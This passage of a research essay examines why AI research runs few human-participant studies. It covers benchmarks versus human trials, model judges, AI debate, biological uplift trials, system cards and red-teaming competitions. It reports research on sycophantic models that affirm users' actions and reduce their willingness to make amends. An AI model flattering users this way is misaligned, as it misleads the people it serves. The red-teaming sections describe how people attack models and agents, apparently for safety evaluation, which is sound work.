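These reviews describe earlier systems and habits, so their percentages may not hold today. But Pičulin and colleagues' 2025 findings on explainable AI suggest that some of the problems remain. Reviewers who distrust a human evaluation may therefore be responding to real faults. If they asked for fewer additions and checked sample sizes more carefully, authors might run fewer but better human studies.

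### Why small studies pay

Higginson and Munafò's 2016 model helps explain why authors don't run larger studies on their own initiative. In the model, a research group divides limited resources between looking for new results and confirming old ones, and chooses how large to make its exploratory studies. A larger study is more likely to detect a real effect but leaves fewer resources for other studies. When careers depend mainly on new findings, the best career strategy is to run small studies, and a group that follows it reaches wrong conclusions in about half of the studies it publishes.

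The flattery trial can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a group can recruit 2,310 participants, one in five of its hypotheses is true, and every real effect is a difference of 10 percentage points, 50 per cent versus 60 per cent. The group could run three studies of 770 people or 21 studies of 110.

On average, the three large studies would produce 0.6 significant results, 20 per cent of them false, and the 21 small studies would produce 1.6, 52 per cent of them false. If reviewers accept significant results without looking closely at sample size, running the small studies would yield almost three times as many publishable findings.

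Small studies are less attractive because a group must apply for ethics approval and write a paper whether it recruits 110 people or 770. If this work used as much of the budget as another 100 participants per study, the money for three large studies would pay for 12 small ones. The small studies would still produce about 0.9 significant results, compared with 0.6 from the large ones. They would lose this advantage if reviewers refused to accept a claim about a modest effect from 110 people. Complaining that a study is too small can therefore improve the evidence, even though it discourages some researchers from collecting any.

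### Model judges replace raters

Authors can now answer many requests for a human evaluation without recruiting anyone, by asking a language model which of two answers is better. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge". In an influential early test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4, then a leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. They also found that model judges could favour an answer because of its length or its position in the prompt.

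The method has since become a research topic in itself. In Xu and colleagues' data, the number of ICLR papers on model judges rose from 72 in 2025 to 230 in 2026, while total submissions grew by much less. This count excludes the many other papers that use a model judge to score their results.

A model judge can compare thousands of answers overnight, so it is well suited to a short rebuttal period. If reviewers accept its scores in place of human ratings, the cheapest kind of human-participant evidence will become rarer. The loss may be small when the judge replaces three tired raters who hadn't agreed on what "helpful" means. It is greater when human ratings would have shown that the judge was wrong.

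Even an automated judge that agreed perfectly with human raters would measure only which answers people prefer. When reviewers accept its scores as evidence of how answers affect users, authors can more easily leave out a user study.

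## Whether tests with people contradict benchmark results

If trials with people usually confirmed benchmark results, alignment research would lose little by running so few trials. Whether they do is hard to check because the two rarely measure the same thing. The most useful studies therefore test a model on the same task both alone and with people.

### Medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues made this comparison in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, an Oxford-led trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. (Andrew Bean was also first author of the review of 445 benchmarks.) Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants imagined they were the patient, chose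 a response and named the conditions they had considered. The team randomly assigned them to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
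| Participants using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users, and the two groups were about equally good at choosing a response.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when given the full scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the team read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

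A standard benchmark would not have predicted this. The models usually passed when the team tested them on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, the models scored above 80 per cent on MedQA but participants' success rate was below 20 per cent. Some of that gap arises because picking an answer from a list is easier than naming a condition. More seriously, the two sets of results were largely uncorrelated, so MedQA could not even show which scenarios people would find difficult.

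Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants and varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the best response either every time or never. When a scenario was ten points easier for simulated patients, choosing a response was only two to three points easier for people (regression slopes of 0.20 to 0.33), rather than the roughly ten points expected if the simulation matched reality. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The slopes are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per model, but the upper ends of their margins of error were below 0.65.

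Participants were pretending to be ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully. Still, the result fits earlier work on professionals. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI help than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the doctors using it.

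### Explanations and over-reliance

Explainable AI is an earlier example. Researchers often judged explanations by technical criteria, such as how faithfully they reflected a model's workings, and assumed that good explanations would lead to better decisions. Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested that assumption in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* by giving people an AI adviser about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but explanations brought no further gain. They made participants more likely to accept the adviser's answer whether or not it was right, a problem known as over-reliance. Bo and colleagues warn that AI safety could repeat this history on a larger scale by investing in technical remedies before anyone has properly studied how the harms affect people.

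*Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes two more disappointing tests. In one, professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases, and none of three popular explanation methods improved their decisions compared with seeing only the model's prediction. In the other, participants did a simplified version of matching papers to reviewers. Most of those who saw text highlighted by explanation methods thought the highlights helped, yet they made worse decisions than people who saw none. Researchers who only asked participants whether the explanations were useful would have reached the wrong conclusion.

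An explanation can also fail in a trial because the task leaves little room for improvement. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman proposes checking for this before testing an explanation on people. Researchers calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with all the information about each case, then compare that with how well they would do by applying the best single policy to every case. Suppose approving every purchase is correct 95 per cent of the time and an ideal analyst would be correct 96 per cent of the time. Even a perfect explanation could then add only one percentage point, so a trial that found no benefit would be weak evidence against explanations in general. The medical trial didn't have this problem, because the models could supply the correct answers and participants had plenty of room to improve.

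### Programming with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, while experts in economics and machine learning predicted cuts of 39 and 38 per cent respectively. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent.

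The slowdown was surprising partly because the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. But the two results are compatible, because the benchmark measures whether a model's code passes automated tests, while the trial measured how long experts took to finish work that met their own project's standards.

METR, which ran the trial, later investigated part of that difference. It asked four maintainers, the people who decide which code a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches from the benchmark without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had adopted, and accepted only 68 per cent of them. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.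 The models could not revise their work in response to comments, as human developers normally would, so the result does not show that they were incapable of writing acceptable code.

Later evidence was closer to the benchmark results. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers. It estimated that AI now cut the time per task by 18 per cent for the ten who had taken part in the first trial and by 4 per cent for the 47 newcomers. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed had left some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One said he or she avoided jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalysed the data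 in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6 per cent overall, and 12 per cent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

Surveys avoid the recruitment problem, but they rely on people's estimates of how much AI helps them, which the first trial showed can be wrong. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 a year later. March 2025 falls within the period of the measured slowdown, although the survey asked about value, not time. METR's staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they remembered the gap between the believed and measured effects of AI.

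The slowdown was a real finding about those developers and the tools of early 2025. By 2026, though, someone who still relied on it would probably have been more wrong than someone who had only followed the rise in benchmark scores.

### Human judges of AI debates

Irving and Askell wanted experiments on people in 2019 mainly to find out whether human judges could make debate work. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported an early experiment in which people read a long text and wrote arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about it. The arguments did not help judges who hadn't read the whole text. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), from later that year, added a round of counter-arguments and again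 found no benefit. These experiments tested the theory of debate, and there was no prediction from model-only tests for them to contradict.

Other forms of assistance did better. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites two studies in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the models sometimes invented problems. Debate was also more useful when debaters could see a text that the judge could not.

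In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested judges who already held strong beliefs. They recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on Covid-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In some sessions, two AI debaters argued opposite sides and answered the judge's questions. In others, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while the single adviser left it slightly lower, at 60.0 per cent.

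Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with language models. Ordinary model judges were right 69.8 per cent of the time, almost exactly the human rate. When the models imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs, their accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent. Rahman and colleagues see this as a reason to consider such models as supervisors, but the more detailed simulation was also a worse predictor of human accuracy. The close match between ordinary model judges and people is encouraging, though the two groups could still have made mistakes on different claims.

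Much debate research now relies on model judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), for example, judges became more accurate as training made the debaters stronger. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) examined whether human and model judges both benefit in this way. They recruited 507 people for five experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the participants started with a false belief about their topic, and the team instructed model judges to hold similar true or false beliefs.

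| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 60.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.3% | 50.8% |

A team would have correctly predicted that debate helps people if it had simulated its judges with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would have predicted no benefit if it had used Claude Sonnet 4. It could not have known which model to trust without the human data.

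The human result is less secure than the headline suggests. Each question had two possible answers, so more than half of the improvement only raised judges' accuracy to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A single adviser left accuracy almost unchanged, at 48.8 per cent, but the published percentages imply only about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' similar result makes a real benefit more likely.

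### Where tests without people were right

Research on flattery gives the best example of agreement between model-only tests and tests with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In the 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues describe one of the datasets, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

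These figures show that models flatter users. To find out whether this affects people, the team ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a plainer model. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The team had checked that the flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so the result is relevant to the products the team tested without participants.

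Anyone who worried about users after reading the model tests would have been right, but could not have worked out the size of the effect from them. Even a study with people could get the size wrong. When 804 participants read about someone else's dispute and imagined being that person, flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 28 per cent. In the live conversations, the reduction was 10 per cent. Both figures measure stated intentions after one exchange rather than actual behaviour.

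In this research, participants' ratings of the flattering model conflicted with evidence of how it affected them. They rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. But it also made them less willing to apologise, so an evaluation that asked only which answers people liked would have favoured it. The same problem arises if developers train a model on those ratings.

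Simulated users have also matched real ones in at least one study of explanations. Chen and Talwalkar describe SimEvals, a method that trains a small model on the information a participant would see. For fraud detection, this is the purchase, the main model's score and the explanation. If adding the explanation doesn't help the small model identify fraud, the explanation probably contains little that would help an analyst. On the fraud task, the results matched those from real analysts, who had not benefited from the explanations. This was an easy test, though, because explanations so often fail to help. SimEvals doesn't imitate how people think, which may be an advantage because it needs no assumptions about their habits. Chen and Talwalkar recommend using it to choose which explanations to test with people, not to replace those tests.

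Benchmarks can also be better at predicting failure than success. METR had its maintainers review some patches, covering 27 software issues, that had failed SWE-bench's automated tests. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. Failing the tests was therefore strong evidence that a patch was unusable, but passing them was a poor guide to whether a maintainer would accept it. Although 27 issues is a small sample, the difference suggests that researchers could use a benchmark to eliminate models that can't do a task and test only the remaining models with participants.

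### Where the studies appeared, and how soon

The table gives the number of months from the end of data collection where that date is known. For three other entries, it gives a limit based on when a trial began, a model came out or a preprint appeared. For the rest, the time is unknown.

| Study | Participants | Main result | Agreement with model-only tests | Place of publication | Months to publication |
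|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | People with an AI adviser | Explanations increased over-reliance | No | CHI, 2021 | Unknown |
| Parrish and colleagues, both experiments | Judges of written arguments | Short debates did not help | No comparison | Preprints, 2022 | Unknown |
| Fraud study in Chen and Talwalkar | Professional fraud analysts | Explanations did not help | Yes, with simulated users | Preprint, 2022 | Unknown |
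| Rahman and colleagues | 68 judges | Debate raised accuracy | Close for ordinary model judges | Preprint, 2025 | Unknown |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 developers | AI slowed work by 19% | No | Preprint, 2025 | About 1 |
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 UK adults | Models did not help people | No | *Nature Medicine*, 2026 | 16 |
| METR, second trial | 57 developers | Probable speedup, size unclear | Yes, in direction | METR's website, 2026 | Under 7 |
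| METR, patch review | 4 maintainers | About half of passing patches unacceptable | On failures more than successes | METR's website, 2026 | Unknown |
| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 people | Flattery reduced willingness to make amends | Yes, in direction | *Science*, 2026 | At least 5 |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 judges | Debate raised accuracy | Depended on the model | NeurIPS, 2026 | At most 11 |

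Prestigious venues do reward some of this work. *Science* and *Nature Medicine* published two of the largest studies, and NeurIPS accepted the debate experiments, which is evidence against the view that machine learning entirely excludes research on people. But the debate paper also contained a lot of conventional machine learning. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions by language models, as well as the decisions of 507 people. Reviewers may have valued the human data because it was unusual, or felt comfortable with the paper because most of the rest was familiar. The acceptance doesn't show which, and a list of published studies leaves out any that those venues rejected.

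Some of these studies were also fairly cheap. The medical trial paid 1,298 participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. The first programming trial paid $150 an hour for roughly 490 hours of work, or about $74,000. Neither figure includes researchers' salaries, but both are far below the biology uplift trial's $1.9 million.

Peer review greatly slowed publication. The last participant in the medical trial finished in October 2024, and the team submitted its paper less than seven months later. Review took more than five months, and publication took another three and a half after acceptance. By the time *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) appeared online in February, the developers of all three models it tested had released newer ones. Becker and colleagues posted their results about a month after they finished collecting data, when many programmers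 were still using the tools they had tested, although Anthropic had already released a successor to the main model. Cheng and colleagues posted a preprint in October 2025, while it could still inform developers, and also received the credit of a *Science* article the following March.

A delay matters less if the failure comes from how people behave. Patients will probably keep leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, whichever model they use. But a newer model might ask better questions and recover the missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it unclear whether people using them will do better, which only another trial could settle.

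### How representative the contradictions are

These ten entries are not a random sample of tests with people. A result that overturns a benchmark is more interesting than one that confirms it, so journals may be more willing to publish it and researchers more willing to write it up. Suppose 100 teams test whether a benchmark's implications hold for people, and 20 find that they don't. If 60 per cent of those contradictions are published but only 20 per cent of the confirmations are, readers will see 12 contradictions and 16 confirmations. They could easily conclude that benchmarks mislead almost half the time, when the true rate is one in five.

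Researchers also choose what to test, and someone who suspects that patients will struggle with a chatbot has more reason to run a trial than someone who expects them to do well. Other pressures work in the opposite direction. A team that has built a benchmark or a simulated user would like to report that it predicts human behaviour, and may leave out a comparison that shows otherwise. Nobody knows which bias is stronger, so the proportion of contradictions in the table can't be used as an estimate for the field.

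Only some of the evidence is about alignment. The debate and flattery experiments address alignment questions directly, but the clearest contradictions come from medicine and programming. These are relevant because some proposals for overseeing AI assume that a person who receives good information from a machine will use it well, and people in the medical trial often did not. An overseer with training, time and a well-designed display might do much better than a member of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms, and the debate experiments suggest that how information is presented matters.

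The way these comparisons came about makes it harder to judge how well model-only tests predict human results. Bean and colleagues registered their plans for the human trial in advance but added the model-only tests afterwards, to help interpret what they had found. Becker and colleagues collected forecasts from experts, so it is known how far the result differed from what the experts expected. Researchers could do the same for benchmarks by drawing a random sample of papers that make claims about users, writing down what each benchmark implies for people before running the trials, and publishing every result. If 30 of 50 claims held up, the estimated success rate would be 60 per cent, with a margin of error from about 46 to 72 per cent. If each of the 50 trials paid its participants the same total as the medical trial did, the payments would come to about £145,000.

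## Evidence produced outside peer review, including red-teaming

AI companies, government institutes and non-profits can publish results on their own websites without peer review. Many also have money and early access to models, and the companies have millions of users. If peer review were the main reason for the shortage of human-participant evidence, these organisations should produce a lot of it. They have run some of the field's largest trials, but many of those trials address only whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

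### Uplift trials in biology

Companies publish many of their safety results in system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe how the company tested it. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, credited only Anthropic with an uplift trial. In that trial, groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to write a plan, some with Anthropic's model Claude and some with only the internet. The comparison seems to cover only recent releases, because OpenAI had published a 100-person trial of GPT-4 in January 2024.

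More companies have run trials since then. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study of 527 people that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic included two new trials in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Reflection, another AI developer, included a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026.

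*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of the $1.9 million laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested novices on computer-based problems. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of its own testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* is the source for the AISI result below.

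| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the main sequence with AI, 6.6% without |
| Los Alamos pilot | 10 staff new to laboratory work | Internet only | Three-day laboratory task | 3 of 5 succeeded at the first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
| AISI, in Transformer | Non-experts | Internet only | Writing a laboratory protocol | Almost five times as likely to write a feasible one with AI |
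| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Problems on a computer | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 139 non-experts in the biology part | Internet search | Written plans | No material gain |
| Anthropic, first trial | 28 biologists with PhD-level training | Internet only, or an older model | Writing a laboratory protocol | Better than internet only, but no complete protocols |
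| Reflection | A small group of novices | Another AI model | Written plans | Not statistically significant |

The clearest gains are on tasks that people can finish at a desk. Laboratory results are harder to interpret, partly because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the main sequence. The observed rates were much lower, and the team estimated that at those rates the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group had more successes on four of the five tasks, and its members usually got further before they stopped. The team pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect but does not rule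 out a modest one.

A benchmark could not have produced some of the other findings. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people with AI became less convinced that it was helping.

The fourfold gain in the study by Zhang and colleagues depends on far fewer people than the full 57 participants for most of the task sets. Ten participants did the work on six of the eight sets, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 typically did one programming task each. With AI, novices beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores, but the models alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The study also appears on ICLR's website, so teams outside universities do not necessarily avoid conferences.

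The Amazon study's result depended on a demanding definition of success. Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests and was at least a tenth of the scale. The gain also had to appear both among people who had the model from the start and among people who used it to revise an earlier plan. No biology measure met all these conditions, but there could still be a smaller real effect.

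The radiological results met the threshold. Amazon then changed the model's training and content filters and repeated the test before release. The second test found no gain above the threshold.

Anthropic's two trials used trained biologists instead of novices and gave them up to 16 hours. In the first, participants with Claude Mythos Preview wrote protocols that averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for participants with an older model. In the second, all ten participants had the new model, so graders had to judge from the finished plans how much it had helped. Without a comparison group, this trial is closer to an expert review than to an uplift trial, which is what Anthropic calls it. The graders rated no plan as both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed.

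Reflection gave its comparison group Kimi K3, a rival model, because it wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to existing risks. That is a reasonable question for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the comparison provides little evidence about how much either model helps a novice compared with the internet.

Government work is hard to assess because much of it stays private. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had tested more than 30 models but had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. AISI also pays for trials elsewhere. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one of these, a randomised trial on hacking with 157 people.

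### Why companies run some trials and not others

By the Future of Life Institute's count, six of the seven companies had no trials to report in mid-2025, although none of them needed a conference's approval to run one. This suggests that removing peer review would not be enough to get trials run. The evidence is imperfect, because company researchers often trained in machine learning and hope to publish at its conferences, so they may share the field's habits.

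Biology is different because companies have made promises about it. Gupta and colleagues cite safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon that tie a model's release to risk thresholds, which commonly refer to the help a model gives non-experts. A company that has promised this needs to know what novices can do with its model, and a benchmark can't fully measure that.

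A company can use the same reasoning to decide when to stop running trials. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, says the company may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. Results from human-run tests in biology and chemistry fill about three of the card's more than 200 pages. They come from expert ratings, attempts by Anthropic's own science fellows, and a tabletop exercise in which all five teams had the model.

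In the tabletop exercise, graders could not reliably tell the work of general biologists from that of specialists, which suggests that the model made up for much of the difference in expertise. This evidence is weak because there were only five teams and none worked without the model. Anthropic may not need stronger evidence, since it had already decided to treat the model as dangerous enough to require safeguards, but other researchers would learn more from a controlled trial.

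### What system cards leave out

A conference reviewer can ask a team how it graded its participants' work, whereas readers of a system card have to rely on what the company chose to include. *STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes a minimum, drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Its checklist asks, among other things:

- what result would show that a model does or does not have a dangerous ability;
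- who the human graders were and how far they agreed;
- how uncertain the scores are;
- how long staff had to interpret the results before release;
- whether anyone notably disagreed with the interpretation.

Commercial pressure limits the time available for studies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes companies producing reports on aggressive schedules, involving several internal and outside teams. An eight-week laboratory trial is hard to fit into such a schedule, but biologists can write a protocol in 16 hours.

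Anthropic's account of its April protocol trial meets some of these requirements. It gives the size of each group, the time allowed and the score that would have caused concern (an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures). It also reports that the groups using the two newer models had three days to finish, while an earlier group had four. It does not explain how Anthropic recruited people or assigned them to groups, or how closely the graders agreed, so a reader can't tell how much of the difference between groups came from the model.

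*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets a standard for the quality of reporting, not of the tests themselves, so following it would not guarantee that a trial is good or that one is run at all. Its main criteria are for benchmarks, and its guidance on uplift studies is preliminary and appears in an appendix.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards report how well people do alone, how well the model does alone and how well they do together, with a margin of error. Anthropic's protocol trial shows why all three matter. The model working alone averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the people who used it. If that holds up in larger samples, a trial of assisted biologists could understate what the model can contribute to a plan, though someone would still have to carry the plan out.

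Some omissions are deliberate and defensible, because a detailed account of a dangerous task could help someone perform it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving the sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publishing that body's statement in the report. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board assess the risks of publication and authorise it. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each had a seat on the board. The team also had approval from an ethics board and registered its main outcome in advance, so the trial received a good deal of scrutiny without conference peer review.

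Formal tests are also losing some of their value as models improve. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: The System Card*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's tests for the most serious risks have drifted towards "vibe checks" because models keep getting top scores on the formal ones. The decision then relies more on human judgment, but in the form of expert opinion, which is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

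### Who does the red-teaming

Companies also pay people to attack their models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large exercise at Anthropic. The team recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and asked them to make a chatbot behave harmfully. The workers rated the success of their own attacks, and the team released 38,961 attacks as a dataset. The main finding was that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew larger, while other types showed no such trend. The paper also reports briefly on the workers, a small minority of whom produced most of the attacks. Reviewers often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

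In August 2023, a public exercise at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, drew 2,244 people, including students and experienced hackers. Each had 50 minutes to attempt some of 21 challenges on models from eight developers, and earned points when judges accepted a result. The organisers reported 17,469 conversations, about 15 per cent of them successful. Points and prizes attract volunteers, but also encourage them to choose the easiest challenges and move on as soon as something works. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often ordinary users would run into the same failures.

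A Google DeepMind team tried to make the attackers' backgrounds part of the design in *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024). Its instructions told each participant which rule to test and, in some tasks, which social group to focus on, so that coverage depended less on what people happened to think of. The team matched some participants to attacks on groups they belonged to. When two raters disagreed about a reply, a third read their reasons and made a judgment. Members of a targeted group were more likely than other raters to judge that a reply broke the rule, a difference that a single success rate would have hidden. The paper appeared at EMNLP, a major language-processing conference, which is some evidence that reviewers will accept red-teaming research that takes participants' backgrounds into account.

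Later competitions have been much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports one in which people attacked 22 AI agents for prize money. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The organisers then used successful attacks to build a benchmark, so other researchers can test new models without recruiting participants.

The red-teaming in Anthropic's September 2026 card was smaller and relied on specialists, who rated how much the model had helped them on a scale from 0 (no more than a simple web search) to 4 (the level of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two chemists rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The chemists may have disagreed so widely because of the tasks they chose, their skill with AI or their standards, but three ratings are too few to tell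 which.

### Why the results are about models

A company pays for red-teaming to find failures it can fix. It can use transcripts of successful attacks to train the next model or improve a filter, and can turn thousands of them into a dataset that other researchers will cite. Information about the attackers has no such immediate use, and collecting it could require an ethics review that the company can otherwise skip. Bo and colleagues describe red-teaming as involving people but treating them as parts of the evaluation pipeline.

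When a red-teaming report omits who the attackers were, even its results about the model are harder to interpret. Suppose experienced attackers succeed in 20 per cent of attempts on a model and beginners in 2 per cent. The overall success rate is 11 per cent if half the attempts come from experienced attackers, but 3.8 per cent if a tenth do. A company could therefore report that a new version was almost three times as safe just because fewer of the attempts on it came from experienced attackers.

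Red-teamers' reports also contain ideas about human oversight that nobody goes on to test. In its September card, Anthropic reports that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. In April, several of the company's experts had concluded that the model helps most where the user knows least. One warned that this might be an illusion, because people have trouble recognising errors outside their own field. Both observations bear on whether a person can supervise a capable model, the question Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to study. Anthropic presents them as impressions, without error counts. A trial could test them by giving specialists and non-specialists the same advice, with known errors, and counting how many each group caught.

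Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI Red-Teaming Is a Sociotechnical System. Now What?*, object to the neglect of red-teamers for a different reason. They argue that researchers should study who does this work, whose values decide what counts as harm, and how producing disturbing material all day affects the workers. Content moderators, who screen posts for social media companies, suffered psychological harm before the industry took much notice. According to Anthropic's September card, the company uses workers from data platforms for adversarial testing and requires fair pay and safe conditions. The card's section on crowd workers omits their number and pay.

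*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) found so little agreement about the purpose, methods and reporting of red-teaming that the term could cover almost anything. A company can therefore truthfully announce that outside experts red-teamed its model without saying how many there were, how long they had or whether their findings changed anything.

### What companies choose to study and release

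In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined which topics companies study. From 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025, they selected 1,178 on safety and reliability and compared the output of five leading companies with that of six US universities. They found that corporate research had become increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release and paid less attention to problems that arise once models are in use. They also found gaps in research on medical and financial uses, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

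Evidence on many of those neglected topics would have to come from users. But the study counted publications, so it can't distinguish companies that don't investigate such harms from companies that investigate them privately. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep the results to itself. A finding that a product makes some users lonelier could damage the company's reputation or help a plaintiff in court, and the methods might reveal how many people use a feature and for what. Employees usually need permission to publish such work, whereas an academic can post a paper online even if a conference rejects it.

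Legal pressure can also favour disclosure. Anthropic's September card describes a framework under which the company assesses and documents serious risks to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. Such rules give companies more reason to test for the risks that regulators name than for other harms, however many users those harms affect.

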